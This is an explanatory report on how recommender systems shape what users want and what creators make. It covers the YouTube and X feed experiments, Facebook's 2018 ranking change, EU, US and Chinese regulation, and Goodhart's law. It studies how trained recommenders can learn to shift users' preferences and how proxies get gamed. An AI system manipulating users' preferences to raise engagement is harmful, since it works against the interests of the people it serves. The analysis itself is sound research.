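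We can't tell from the numbers alone which self is right. The −100 and +100 could also describe a man who hates his first weeks of exercise and later loves it. The mathematics would be the same as in Bob's case, but many people would want the system to encourage him. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling their example so that the influence seems desirable.

Requiring every possible self to agree avoids this choice but needs a definition of doing nothing. A blank page, random posts and newest-first posts could each count as doing nothing, but they would affect people differently. Even a newest-first feed isn't neutral, because past rankings have influenced whom people follow.

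### Rabbit holes on YouTube

The best-known claim about preference shift is that YouTube led viewers down a "rabbit hole" to ever more extreme politics. Early research mostly pointed that way. Of the seven studies of extremist content covered in *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, six implicated the recommender in pathways to such content. But a pathway can exist without viewers following it or being changed by it.

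Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) review this work in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*. In an influential 2019 study, Ribeiro and colleagues traced nearly six million commenters and found that people who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment on extreme ones later. Comments don't show whether recommendations caused this or whether these people were already looking for extreme videos. A 2021 study of web browsing found that people often reached videos through links on other sites.

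Automated accounts can isolate the recommender's effect. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 of them in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, but the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed them. The share from extremist, conspiratorial and other problematic channels did grow, most of all for right-leaning accounts. Liu and colleagues report that another team gave bots the histories of real users and found that an extremist history quickly stopped influencing YouTube's recommendations once a bot switched to moderate videos. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of a 2024 paper on the subject, said that following the algorithm at random would probably lead to less radical content than people typically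 watch (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

These audits measure what YouTube recommends, but they can't measure whether recommendations change preferences, because bots have none. The same limit applies to newer audits such as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, which found that TikTok's recommendations to bots leaned Republican. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, so later audits can't rule out a stronger effect before then.

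Liu and colleagues tested how recommendations affect people by building a site that looked like YouTube and filling it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. One randomly assigned group got mostly recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched, while the other got an even balance of both sides. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy views in three experiments with 7,851 people. The later journal version, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, reports no detectable polarization across four experiments with just under 9,000 people.

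This is strong evidence against a quick effect on typical viewers. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to Penn's Computational Social Science Lab. The researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. They also measured political opinions, and a person could come to want more angry videos without changing their opinion about the minimum wage.

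### Switching an algorithm off and on

Experiments on real platforms last longer. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to reverse-chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concludes from this study and its companions that there are limits to how much changing feeds can depolarize people.

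Removing an algorithm after years of use is a weak test of what it did in those years, because its earlier effects may persist. The 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, since about a quarter of its 4,965 participants already used the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks.

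Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations (SD) in a conservative direction on an index of policy priorities and current events (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. If index scores followed a bell curve, a random person who switched would be more conservative than a random person who stayed about 53% of the time. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the index (0.02 SD). Neither switch changed party identification or hostility between the parties, although researchers have reduced such hostility with their own reranking of X.

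The likely mechanism is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed more posts by conservative activists and fewer from news organizations, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% compared with 8.0%). Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts, which would explain why turning it off changes so little.

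The asymmetry is unlikely to be chance. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the index should have fallen by about 0.12 SD, but it rose by 0.02. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that gap is nearly three standard errors. However, people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for traits such as age and education, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in personality and react differently to the same posts. Most of the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample is too small to test this reliably. The results also cover only one summer on X, under one owner.

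### From an incentive to a deployed system

The study is good evidence that a live feed changed people's views and whom they followed, but not that it did so because the change made users more profitable. X's feed largely ranked posts by predicted reactions, so it could have moved opinions because conservative posts drew more reactions, even if X gained nothing from the change in opinion. The new views may also reflect new information or persuasion rather than a change in what people ultimately want.

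A system can learn to shift users' preferences only if its training or selection rewards it for what users do after they have changed. Some deployed systems meet this condition, such as Kuaishou's policy for shortening the time between visits. That policy's gains took months to level off, which could be because users' tastes changed slowly or because users slowly formed habits around tastes they already had. The theorem and the simulations show that an incentive to shift preferences can exist and that some training methods lead systems to act on it, but none of the experiments on people tested whether a deployed recommender does this.

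A platform could test this with the method Google used to measure ad blindness. It would give one random group a long-horizon recommender and another a one-step recommender for several months, then show both groups the same items, chosen without using anyone's history. Both groups had the same tastes to begin with, so if they now chose differently, the recommenders must have changed those tastes rather than just learned them. The platform could repeat the comparison a month later to rule out passing moods, and ask people about their beliefs and wishes to help separate new information from new wants. It would still have to decide which group's preferences to treat as the baseline.

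## How creators and users adapt to the ranking rule

A recommender affects what people make as well as what they want. If a feed starts to favour replies, publishers learn to write posts that draw replies, and the next model trains on those posts. Users adapt too, for instance by skipping a video they would enjoy so that they aren't shown more like it. The data a platform collects under one ranking rule may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen under another.

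### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, and the high rate makes a default more likely. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

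Their simplest example is a biased coin, but a feed with invented numbers works the same way. Suppose that people would share 60% of quarrels and 40% of lessons if the ranking had no influence. The model predicts a rate of $0.5 + \theta$ for quarrels and $0.5 - \theta$ for lessons. The larger $\theta$ is, the more effort creators move from lessons to quarrels, which changes the true rates to $0.5 \pm (0.1 + 0.25\,\theta)$. Each time the platform retrains on the data produced under its last model, it gets

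$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.1 + 0.25\,\theta_t$$

$\theta$ starts at zero, rises to 0.1, 0.125 and 0.131, and settles at $0.1/(1-0.25) \approx 0.133$. The model then correctly predicts that people share 63.3% of quarrels, but a quarter of the gap between quarrels and lessons exists only because of the ranking.

Retraining also does not find the model with the lowest error. With $\theta = 0.2$, the platform would predict 70% for quarrels when the true rate is 65%, but its average squared error would fall from 0.2322 to 0.2300. The error would fall because one-sided outcomes are easier to predict, as in the simulated news recommender.

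Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data respond only mildly to the model. Otherwise it may never settle. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), an overview of later work, describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps between models. But a stable model isn't necessarily a good one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where such methods settle on the model with the highest error.

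### Quality and lures

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, treat creators as players in a game for exposure. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality $q$ and its amount of lures $g$, such as sensational headlines. In the simplest version of the model,

$$\text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{cost} = q + \gamma g, \qquad \text{utility} = \alpha + q - \frac{g}{t}$$

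Here $\alpha$ is what an item made without effort is worth to the user, $t$ is the user's tolerance for lures, and $\gamma < 1$ is the cost of a lure relative to quality. The user would refuse any item with negative utility, so the platform shows the item with the most engagement among the rest. Its creator gains 1, and all creators pay their costs.

A lure adds as much engagement as a unit of quality and is easier to produce, so creators add lures until one more would make the user refuse the item. After that, they have to offset each further lure with some quality. In equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing strategy alone, items have just enough quality for users to tolerate their lures. Creators choose the exact amounts at random, because a rival could beat any predictable choice by offering slightly more.

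The table shows the average item a user sees when there are two creators, lures are free ($\gamma = 0$), $\alpha = 0.5$ and $t = 1$.

| Ranking | Quality | Lures | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |

Random ranking gives creators no reason to make an effort, but it can leave users better off than engagement ranking. Immorlica and colleagues prove that it always does when users have the same tolerance for lures and $\alpha$ is positive. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, users get no benefit from either ranking. With two types of user, either ranking can be better for users. Ranking by quality is an ideal case, since platforms usually can't observe quality directly.

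Making lures harder to make can lower quality. If $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 0.1 in the example, the average quality of the item shown falls from 0.67 to 0.56, because creators spend more of their effort on lures. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula could improve quality by making the formula easier to game. But the user's utility in the example is practically zero at either value of $\gamma$, so the extra quality would only offset the additional lures.

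Ranking by engagement can produce less total engagement than ranking by quality. If users differ widely in their tolerance, each creator targets one type of user and invests little because the potential audience is small.

The model predicts that items with more lures also have higher quality. In data from the Twitter audit, the researchers found that angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the personalized feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support because the researchers used likes to measure quality, and people may like a tweet for its anger. The model also assumes that users know an item's value before they open it. Clickbait often works because users don't know this, so real users could get negative value from what they open.

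### Whether creators specialize

Creators also choose which users to please. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) represent each user and item as a list of numbers, as in matrix factorization. An item's cost is its overall size raised to a power $\beta$. Suppose one user cares only about humour and another only about information. An item with one unit of either has size 1 and costs 1, so two separate items cost 2. A single item with one unit of both has size $\sqrt{2}$ and costs $2^{\beta/2}$. This is less than the cost of two separate items if $\beta$ is below 2 and more if it is above 2.

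In this case, creators can all settle on the same blend of humour and information when $\beta$ is at most 2, and they specialize when it is higher, regardless of how many creators there are. Competition reduces profits to zero when creators don't specialize, but specialists can make a profit because they face less competition in each genre.

The recommender's settings also affect what creators make. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which a "temperature" determines how evenly the platform spreads exposure across items. If a fan's predicted score is 1 for a niche item and 0.5 for a mainstream one, the fan sees the niche item 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 62% of the time at a temperature of 1. At high temperatures, a creator's exposure depends mostly on the item's average score across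 all users, so everyone makes items for the average user. At low temperatures, creators look for niches and defend them. Simulations with film and music ratings showed the same pattern.

More exploration could therefore make content less varied, although it is supposed to help niche items. The gains on Google's short-video service are consistent with this, because the service reserved slots for new videos instead of spreading all exposure more evenly. Hron and colleagues add that A/B tests miss creators' responses partly because a platform can't easily put creators in separate test groups without hiding their work from some users. They propose simulating these responses before launching a new ranking.

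Both models assume that creators understand the system and fully control how it represents their work. Real creators rely on audience statistics and trial and error, so the models are a better guide to the direction of an incentive than to its size.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case of creators adapting to a new rule began in January 2018, when Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that start conversations. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) warned that pages whose posts drew few comments could lose the most reach. Facebook would still demote "engagement bait" that pushed people to comment, but a post can start an angry argument without asking for comments.

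Mark Zuckerberg said the change would improve users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reports that the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook measured "meaningful" interaction in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook multiplied these points by a factor that depended on how the people involved were connected. According to the television station KVIA, Facebook based the points on experiments that gave some posts extra likes and others extra comments, then estimated how many more original posts their authors would write. The 30 points for a significant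 comment thus reflected its effect on the person who received it, not the value of the post to its readers.

In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse. Well-being did not measurably improve in the holdout comparison described earlier.

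Publishers and political parties noticed what the new ranking rewarded. In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, together they carried as much weight as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

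An internal Facebook report from April 2019 describes similar pressure on political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

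These reports are good evidence that the ranking influenced what some organizations published, since the decision-makers gave it as their reason. They are weaker evidence about its total effect. BuzzFeed, which had lost 13% of its traffic, had an interest in blaming the algorithm, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate. Not all provocative publishers benefited, since the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic. Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated news on Facebook about 14 months after the change, but it noted that such content might have risen anyway. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed.

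Facebook's data scientists also blamed the heavy weight on reshares. Misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and one part of the ranking promoted posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. Early tests showed that reducing this "downstream" term for civic and health content limited the spread of false posts, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. Staff proposed a wider change, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not accept a significant loss of meaningful social interactions, a measure that had by then become a goal in itself.

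Facebook later retreated further. By September 2020, emoji reactions were worth at most 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote civic posts, and that two other platforms at their workshop also had special ranking rules for civic and health content. These exceptions leave the original incentive in place for anything the platform does not classify as civic or health content.

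### Copied and machine-made posts

BuzzFeed wrote its own posts, but copying takes less work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular Facebook pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They relied mainly on copying content that had already drawn high engagement. Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links for periods in 2021 and 2022, and between 60% and 80% of the entries failed basic quality checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the content unoriginal.

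Generative AI makes it possible to produce new variations on a successful post with almost no effort. If this brings in more competitors, the model by Immorlica and colleagues suggests that average quality might fall. In the example with free lures, the average quality of the item shown is $P/(2P-1)$ for $P$ creators, which is 0.67 for two creators, 0.53 for ten, and close to 0.5 for very many. Quality falls because each creator has a smaller chance of winning and invests less. Generative AI could also raise quality if it makes good work easier to produce, as well as lures. In this example, though, users would still get zero utility under engagement ranking, because creators would add lures to match the higher quality.

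This is a prediction from a simple model, not a measurement of real feeds. The selection rule also matters, because bots that write for Community Notes need shared approval, and outrage attracts comments more easily than it wins shared approval.

### Users who train their feeds

Users also act with the algorithm in mind. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) cites interviews and a large experiment in which people liked or commented strategically to shape their own feeds. Haupt and colleagues, writing on unfair outcomes, and Cen and colleagues, writing on trustworthy algorithms, had earlier modeled this behavior as a game between one user and a platform.

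Strategic behaviour makes engagement harder to interpret as revealed preference. Suppose a woman gets a value $v$ from watching a clip now and expects a further value $d$ from its effect on her future feed. She watches if

$$v + d > 0$$

Suppose a user would enjoy a quarrel clip ($v = 2$) but skips it because she expects that watching it would fill her feed with quarrels for a week ($d = -5$). A platform that infers $v$ from the skip wrongly concludes she wouldn't have enjoyed the clip. If it then changes the algorithm so that one view has less influence ($d = -1$), she starts watching quarrels, though her tastes haven't changed. Off-policy evaluation would have missed this, because it assumes users respond the same way after the algorithm changes.

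Her skip is still useful evidence of what she wants in her feed. Like pressing "not interested", it expresses a considered preference that an impulsive click would have hidden. But this works only if she is roughly right about how the algorithm will respond. If she wrongly believes that only likes count and watches the clip without liking it, her feed will still show her quarrels for a week.

Some users try to change other people's feeds. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. The sample is small, but users also organize campaigns. Some TikTok book communities, for example, promote marginalized authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses these authors.

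Fedorova and colleagues show how a campaign can help a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns in its data. In a simplified example, nine users each rate a popular book 1, and one user rates a niche book 1. Each pattern's strength, called its singular value, is $\sqrt{9} = 3$ for the popular book and 1 for the niche book. If the system ignores patterns weaker than 1.5, it learns nothing about the niche reader and recommends the popular book.

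Now three of the nine also rate the niche book 0.9, although they have no interest in it. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 1.53, so the system keeps that pattern and recommends the niche book to its fan. The three still get the popular book because they rated it higher. A rating of 0.5 would have been too low to help the fan, and with a rating above 1, the system would have recommended the niche book to the three as well.

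In this model, the platform also gains, whether it values accurate recommendations or more engagement. Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea by training a language-model recommender on altered data from the book site Goodreads. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, with little loss of overall accuracy. But the simulated campaign included 80% of the users who mainly read popular books, far more than a real campaign is likely to attract.

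The three volunteers' ratings misrepresent their own taste, but they improve the recommendations. A publisher could submit the same ratings from three fake accounts for a book that nobody wants, and the system could not distinguish the two cases from the ratings alone.

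## Laws on ranking objectives and non-profiled feeds

Platforms choose what their rankings reward, and creators and users adapt. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have begun to limit that choice, mostly with four legal tools.

| Tool | What the platform must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish the main criteria behind its ranking | EU Digital Services Act, Article 27; China's 2022 rules |
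| Non-profiled feed | Offer a feed that doesn't rely on predictions about the individual | Article 38; China's 2022 rules |
| Risk duties | Assess the harm its design may cause, and reduce it | Articles 34 and 35 |
| Restrictions | Stop using a feature or signal, for everyone or for minors | Laws in California and New York |

Disclosure rules don't change the ranking, and a non-profiled option changes the feed only for people who choose it. Duties to assess and reduce risks can cover the value model, but a regulator has to show that the platform misjudged a risk or did too little about it. Restricting a particular feature or signal is more direct, but whoever writes the restriction has to know which one causes the harm.

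### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 27 requires a platform to explain in its terms of service which criteria matter most in its recommendations, why they matter, and how users can change them. If the platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them in the part of the app where the ranking appears. The article doesn't require numerical weights, so a platform can describe its value model in words.

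Articles 34, 35 and 38 apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use *profiling*, which EU law defines as automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their interests. This version doesn't have to be reverse-chronological. TikTok's, for example, shows videos popular in the user's area and around the world.

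Article 34 requires a yearly assessment of "systemic risks", and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains that the risks include serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and that the measures can include changing the recommender. Neither article mentions a specific signal such as watch time.

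Platforms write these assessments themselves. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) reports that Facebook's and Instagram's assessments don't treat addictive design as a separate risk. TikTok's 2023 report listed ten risks without mentioning excessive use. TikTok added a category for "online well-being" in 2024, after the European Commission, the EU's executive, began investigating it.

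### The TikTok case

The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024. On 6 February 2026 it issued preliminary findings on addictive design, which covered infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender. Desmarais reports in *TikTok’s 'addictive' design breaches EU law, European Commission says* that the Commission considered TikTok's screen-time warnings too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for parents. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

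The Commission also accused TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app. Kuaishou counted more frequent opening as a success in its retention policy. A company can thus take frequent opening as a sign of satisfaction while a regulator takes it as a sign of harm, and neither can tell from the frequency alone which one it reflects.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's ranking. They concern "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. SCL, a technology-law society, summarizes two complaints about TikTok's safeguards: measures to vary the feed don't reduce repetition enough, and the "not interested" button may fail because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's explicit choice to see less.

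The Commission wants TikTok to "rely more on users' explicit preferences" and "disable viewing time as an indicator to recommend content", as quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. It also wants easier-to-use controls and regular tests of the algorithm. TikTok replied that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate", distort how the platform works, and leave out the direct control it gives users. A senior official acknowledged that the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

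Kaplan and colleagues' audit of TikTok partly supports the Commission. The "Not Interested" button worked, but the rejected topic sometimes came back once an account resumed watching, as one would expect if viewing can outweigh an earlier instruction. The audit didn't cover videos about mental health or body image.

TikTok's risk report offers little evidence either way. It describes "dispersion" models that avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that may become problematic with repetition. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), Isola points out that the report doesn't specify how much repetition the models allow. TikTok rates the remaining risk as "Medium" partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it removed, but dispersion applies to videos that break no rules. TikTok also measures its user tools by how many people adopt them. A better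 measure would be how many similar videos a user gets after the first one, with and without the safeguard.

These findings are not final. TikTok can examine the file, reply and offer changes, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission decides against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026), published on 24 November, reports five sets of accusations against TikTok but no fine.

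Critics find this too slow. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) argues that the Commission could already intervene. By early December, the Commission had made preliminary findings in 20 DSA cases and fined three companies, Temu, AliExpress and X, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission answers that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

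### Facebook, Instagram and the Dutch ruling

In July 2026 the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. It suggested that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce more effective breaks, and make the recommender optimize less for engagement, according to Spider's Web's *Unia uderza w uzależniające aplikacje*. That case is still open. Meta made binding commitments on 30 November, but they concern reports of illegal content and appeals against moderation. A Commission spokesperson said that platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in the other investigations (The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*).

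Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group, sued Meta for hiding the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram and returning users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option easy to reach and to preserve users' choice of feed. The judge treated the constant resetting as a manipulative design that the DSA forbids, and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day Meta failed to comply, up to €5 million. The ruling is provisional because it came in summary proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal.

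The court only had to check whether a choice that Article 38 guarantees was still in place after the user closed the app, not whether profiled feeds harm anyone. Proving that a ranking signal damages mental health is much harder, which may help explain why the Commission's cases take years.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices. It would let users turn off features such as infinite scroll. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

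The main dispute is about defaults. Some members of the European Parliament object that an off switch hidden in the settings puts the responsibility on users, and the Social Democratic group wants non-personalized recommendations by default (The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes the same criticism for the rights network EDRi in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, though she welcomes much of the proposal. A separate proposal for minors, the EU KIDS Act, would restrict such features directly.

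### American and Chinese rules

American states have focused on children. The Knight-Georgetown Institute counts more than 75 bills on social media algorithms across 35 states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and companies or trade groups challenged many of those in court.

In 2024, New York and California passed laws that bar platforms from showing "addictive feeds" to under-18s without a parent's consent. Under the laws' similar definitions, a feed is addictive if it selects or ranks users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the viewer has chosen to follow. The laws therefore restrict personalization in general, including personalization based on survey answers. They would require consent for a feed that ranked posts by predicted satisfaction, but not for a newest-first feed, even if it contained many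 hostile arguments.

The trade group NetChoice challenged California's law. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left the restrictions on feeds in place but blocked a rule on hiding like counts. California has since passed a stricter law that bars platforms from giving under-16s access to potentially addictive features. Engadget reports that Google, Meta and TikTok sued over it in November 2026. In Alabama, TikTok avoided a trial in September by agreeing to pay at least $100 million and add time limits and other restrictions for teenagers.

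China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Providers must explain the basic principles of their recommendations, offer an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or a way to switch recommendations off, and let users choose or delete the tags used to target them. They may not design algorithms that induce addiction. These controls resemble European ones and in some respects go further, since the DSA has no equivalent rule on tags. The rules also give the government more control over what everyone sees, because providers must promote "mainstream values" and those whose services can shape public opinion must register their algorithms with the state.

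### What a non-profiled feed changes

Few people choose non-profiled feeds. An unnamed European Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok users pick the non-personalized feed, according to Infobae. If that share applies to TikTok's 170 million EU users, about 340,000 of them pick it.

The low figure of 0.2% could mean that people prefer the personalized feed, don't know about the other one, or tried it and found it dull. Instagram's setting for hiding like counts showed how much a default can matter. A platform could test these explanations by randomly assigning new users different default feeds, with an equally visible switch in each, and asking after a month which feed they want to keep. If most people in both groups chose the personalized feed, the 0.2% would look much more like a real preference.

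A non-profiled feed that ignores what a person watches can't respond to an evening of sad videos by finding more of them for that person. But Article 38 doesn't forbid ranking by engagement. A feed can rank a country's most-watched videos using everyone's watch time instead of one person's, so creators still gain by making clips that hold attention. People with unusual tastes lose most, because a video that a small group loves rarely reaches the top of a national list.

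Newest-first feeds favour accounts that post often. An account that posts 20 times a day gets 20 chances to be at the top, compared with one for a friend who posts once. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that such feeds reward spam-like behaviour for this reason. In the 2020 election experiment, newest-first feeds also showed people more political and untrustworthy content.

### Whether banning one signal works

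The case for removing viewing time is strongest for the videos the Commission is worried about. Someone may stay on a clip about self-starvation because it is upsetting, and the system will treat the time spent watching as a sign of interest. A like or a follow at least requires a decision. Epstein and colleagues' findings give some support to relying on likes and reposts, but not on replies.

Removing a signal helps only if a better one replaces it. In the invented feed, the quarrel clip stays first if the platform replaces watch time with clicks, but falls to last if the platform ranks only by the predicted "worth your time" answer. The Commission's request for more weight on explicit preferences therefore matters at least as much as the ban.

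The closest real example is Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which reduced time spent but led publishers and political parties to provoke arguments. Facebook made the change voluntarily and chose the new ranking objective itself, but a company under a legal ban would face the same temptation. If its teams still have to raise daily use, they will look for ranking weights that raise it and that the law still allows.

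It is also unclear what "disable" would cover. TikTok could remove predicted viewing time from the value model but still use past viewing to predict likes. A stricter ban would remove viewing time from every prediction, and might then have to cover quick swipes, since they also record short viewing times. But models that predict survey answers rely heavily on behaviour, so banning viewing data altogether could make it harder to estimate the preferences that the Commission wants TikTok to respect.

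### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones a false one. Its expert group would allow personalization and engagement data but require platforms to:

- publish the input data and weights of their recommenders, the metrics they use for long-term user value, and the metrics by which they judge product teams
- offer several recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term value, and honour users' stated preferences about what to show or block
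- give minors a long-term-value feed by default, or a non-personalized one if the platform knows too little about what benefits them
- run the year-long holdouts described earlier, with independent audits.

Outside the United States, it would extend the long-term-value default to adults and require platforms to measure harm to groups at particular risk.

Publishing the metrics for product teams is probably the most useful item, because it addresses the company's own goals, which a ban on one signal doesn't change. The misreadings of X's code showed that published weights are harder to interpret, because outsiders can't see the predictions that the weights multiply.

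The term "long-term value" is the weak point, because a platform could satisfy the rule by measuring retention or asking a conveniently worded survey question. Audited holdouts would show whether the chosen measure improved, but not whether it was the right one. The institute also lists a long comment among the stronger and less ambiguous signals of what a user wants, which is hard to reconcile with the angry comments on BuzzFeed's post.

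### Free speech and innovation

In the United States, the main objection to such laws is that ranking is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated feeds that apply a platform's own content standards as protected expression. It left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. On that reasoning, a platform that ranks only by predicted watch time has a weaker claim to protection than one that adds quality scores. Actual value models mix the two, so courts may have to examine each feed separately. A state would probably have more trouble requiring a particular quality score than limiting the use of viewing time.

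The US government has also criticized the EU's enforcement as censorship and threatened tariffs, according to Cyprus Mail's *addictive tiktok charged with breaching eu rules* (2026). The November findings don't require TikTok to delete any lawful video, but a duty to break up sequences about body image reduces the reach of lawful speech. An inaccurate classifier could demote advice on recovering from an eating disorder along with videos that make the disorder worse.

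The innovation objection is that a rule about the signals platforms use now may block a better design later. This applies most to the state laws, which treat almost all personalization alike, and to a strict ban on viewing data. It applies less to Articles 34 and 35, which let a platform choose its own remedy as long as it works. Because of that flexibility, TikTok has to guess how much repetition the Commission would accept, and the Commission has to judge TikTok's remedy mostly from TikTok's own data.

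## Optimizing learned proxies in recommenders and AI assistants

If the Commission makes TikTok stop ranking by viewing time, TikTok will rank by another proxy instead. AI assistants such as ChatGPT are also optimized for a proxy, because companies train them partly on how people rate their answers. The problem with optimizing proxies is known as *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

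### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example in a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects for error in the scores | The video with the highest predicted satisfaction is often one the model overrates |
| Extremal | Proxy and goal are related differently at extreme values | Longer watching usually means more interest, but in the longest sessions autoplay may be running in an empty room |
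| Causal | Raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Weekly notifications increase seven-day activity without improving the app |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | Publishers provoke arguments because comments increase their reach |

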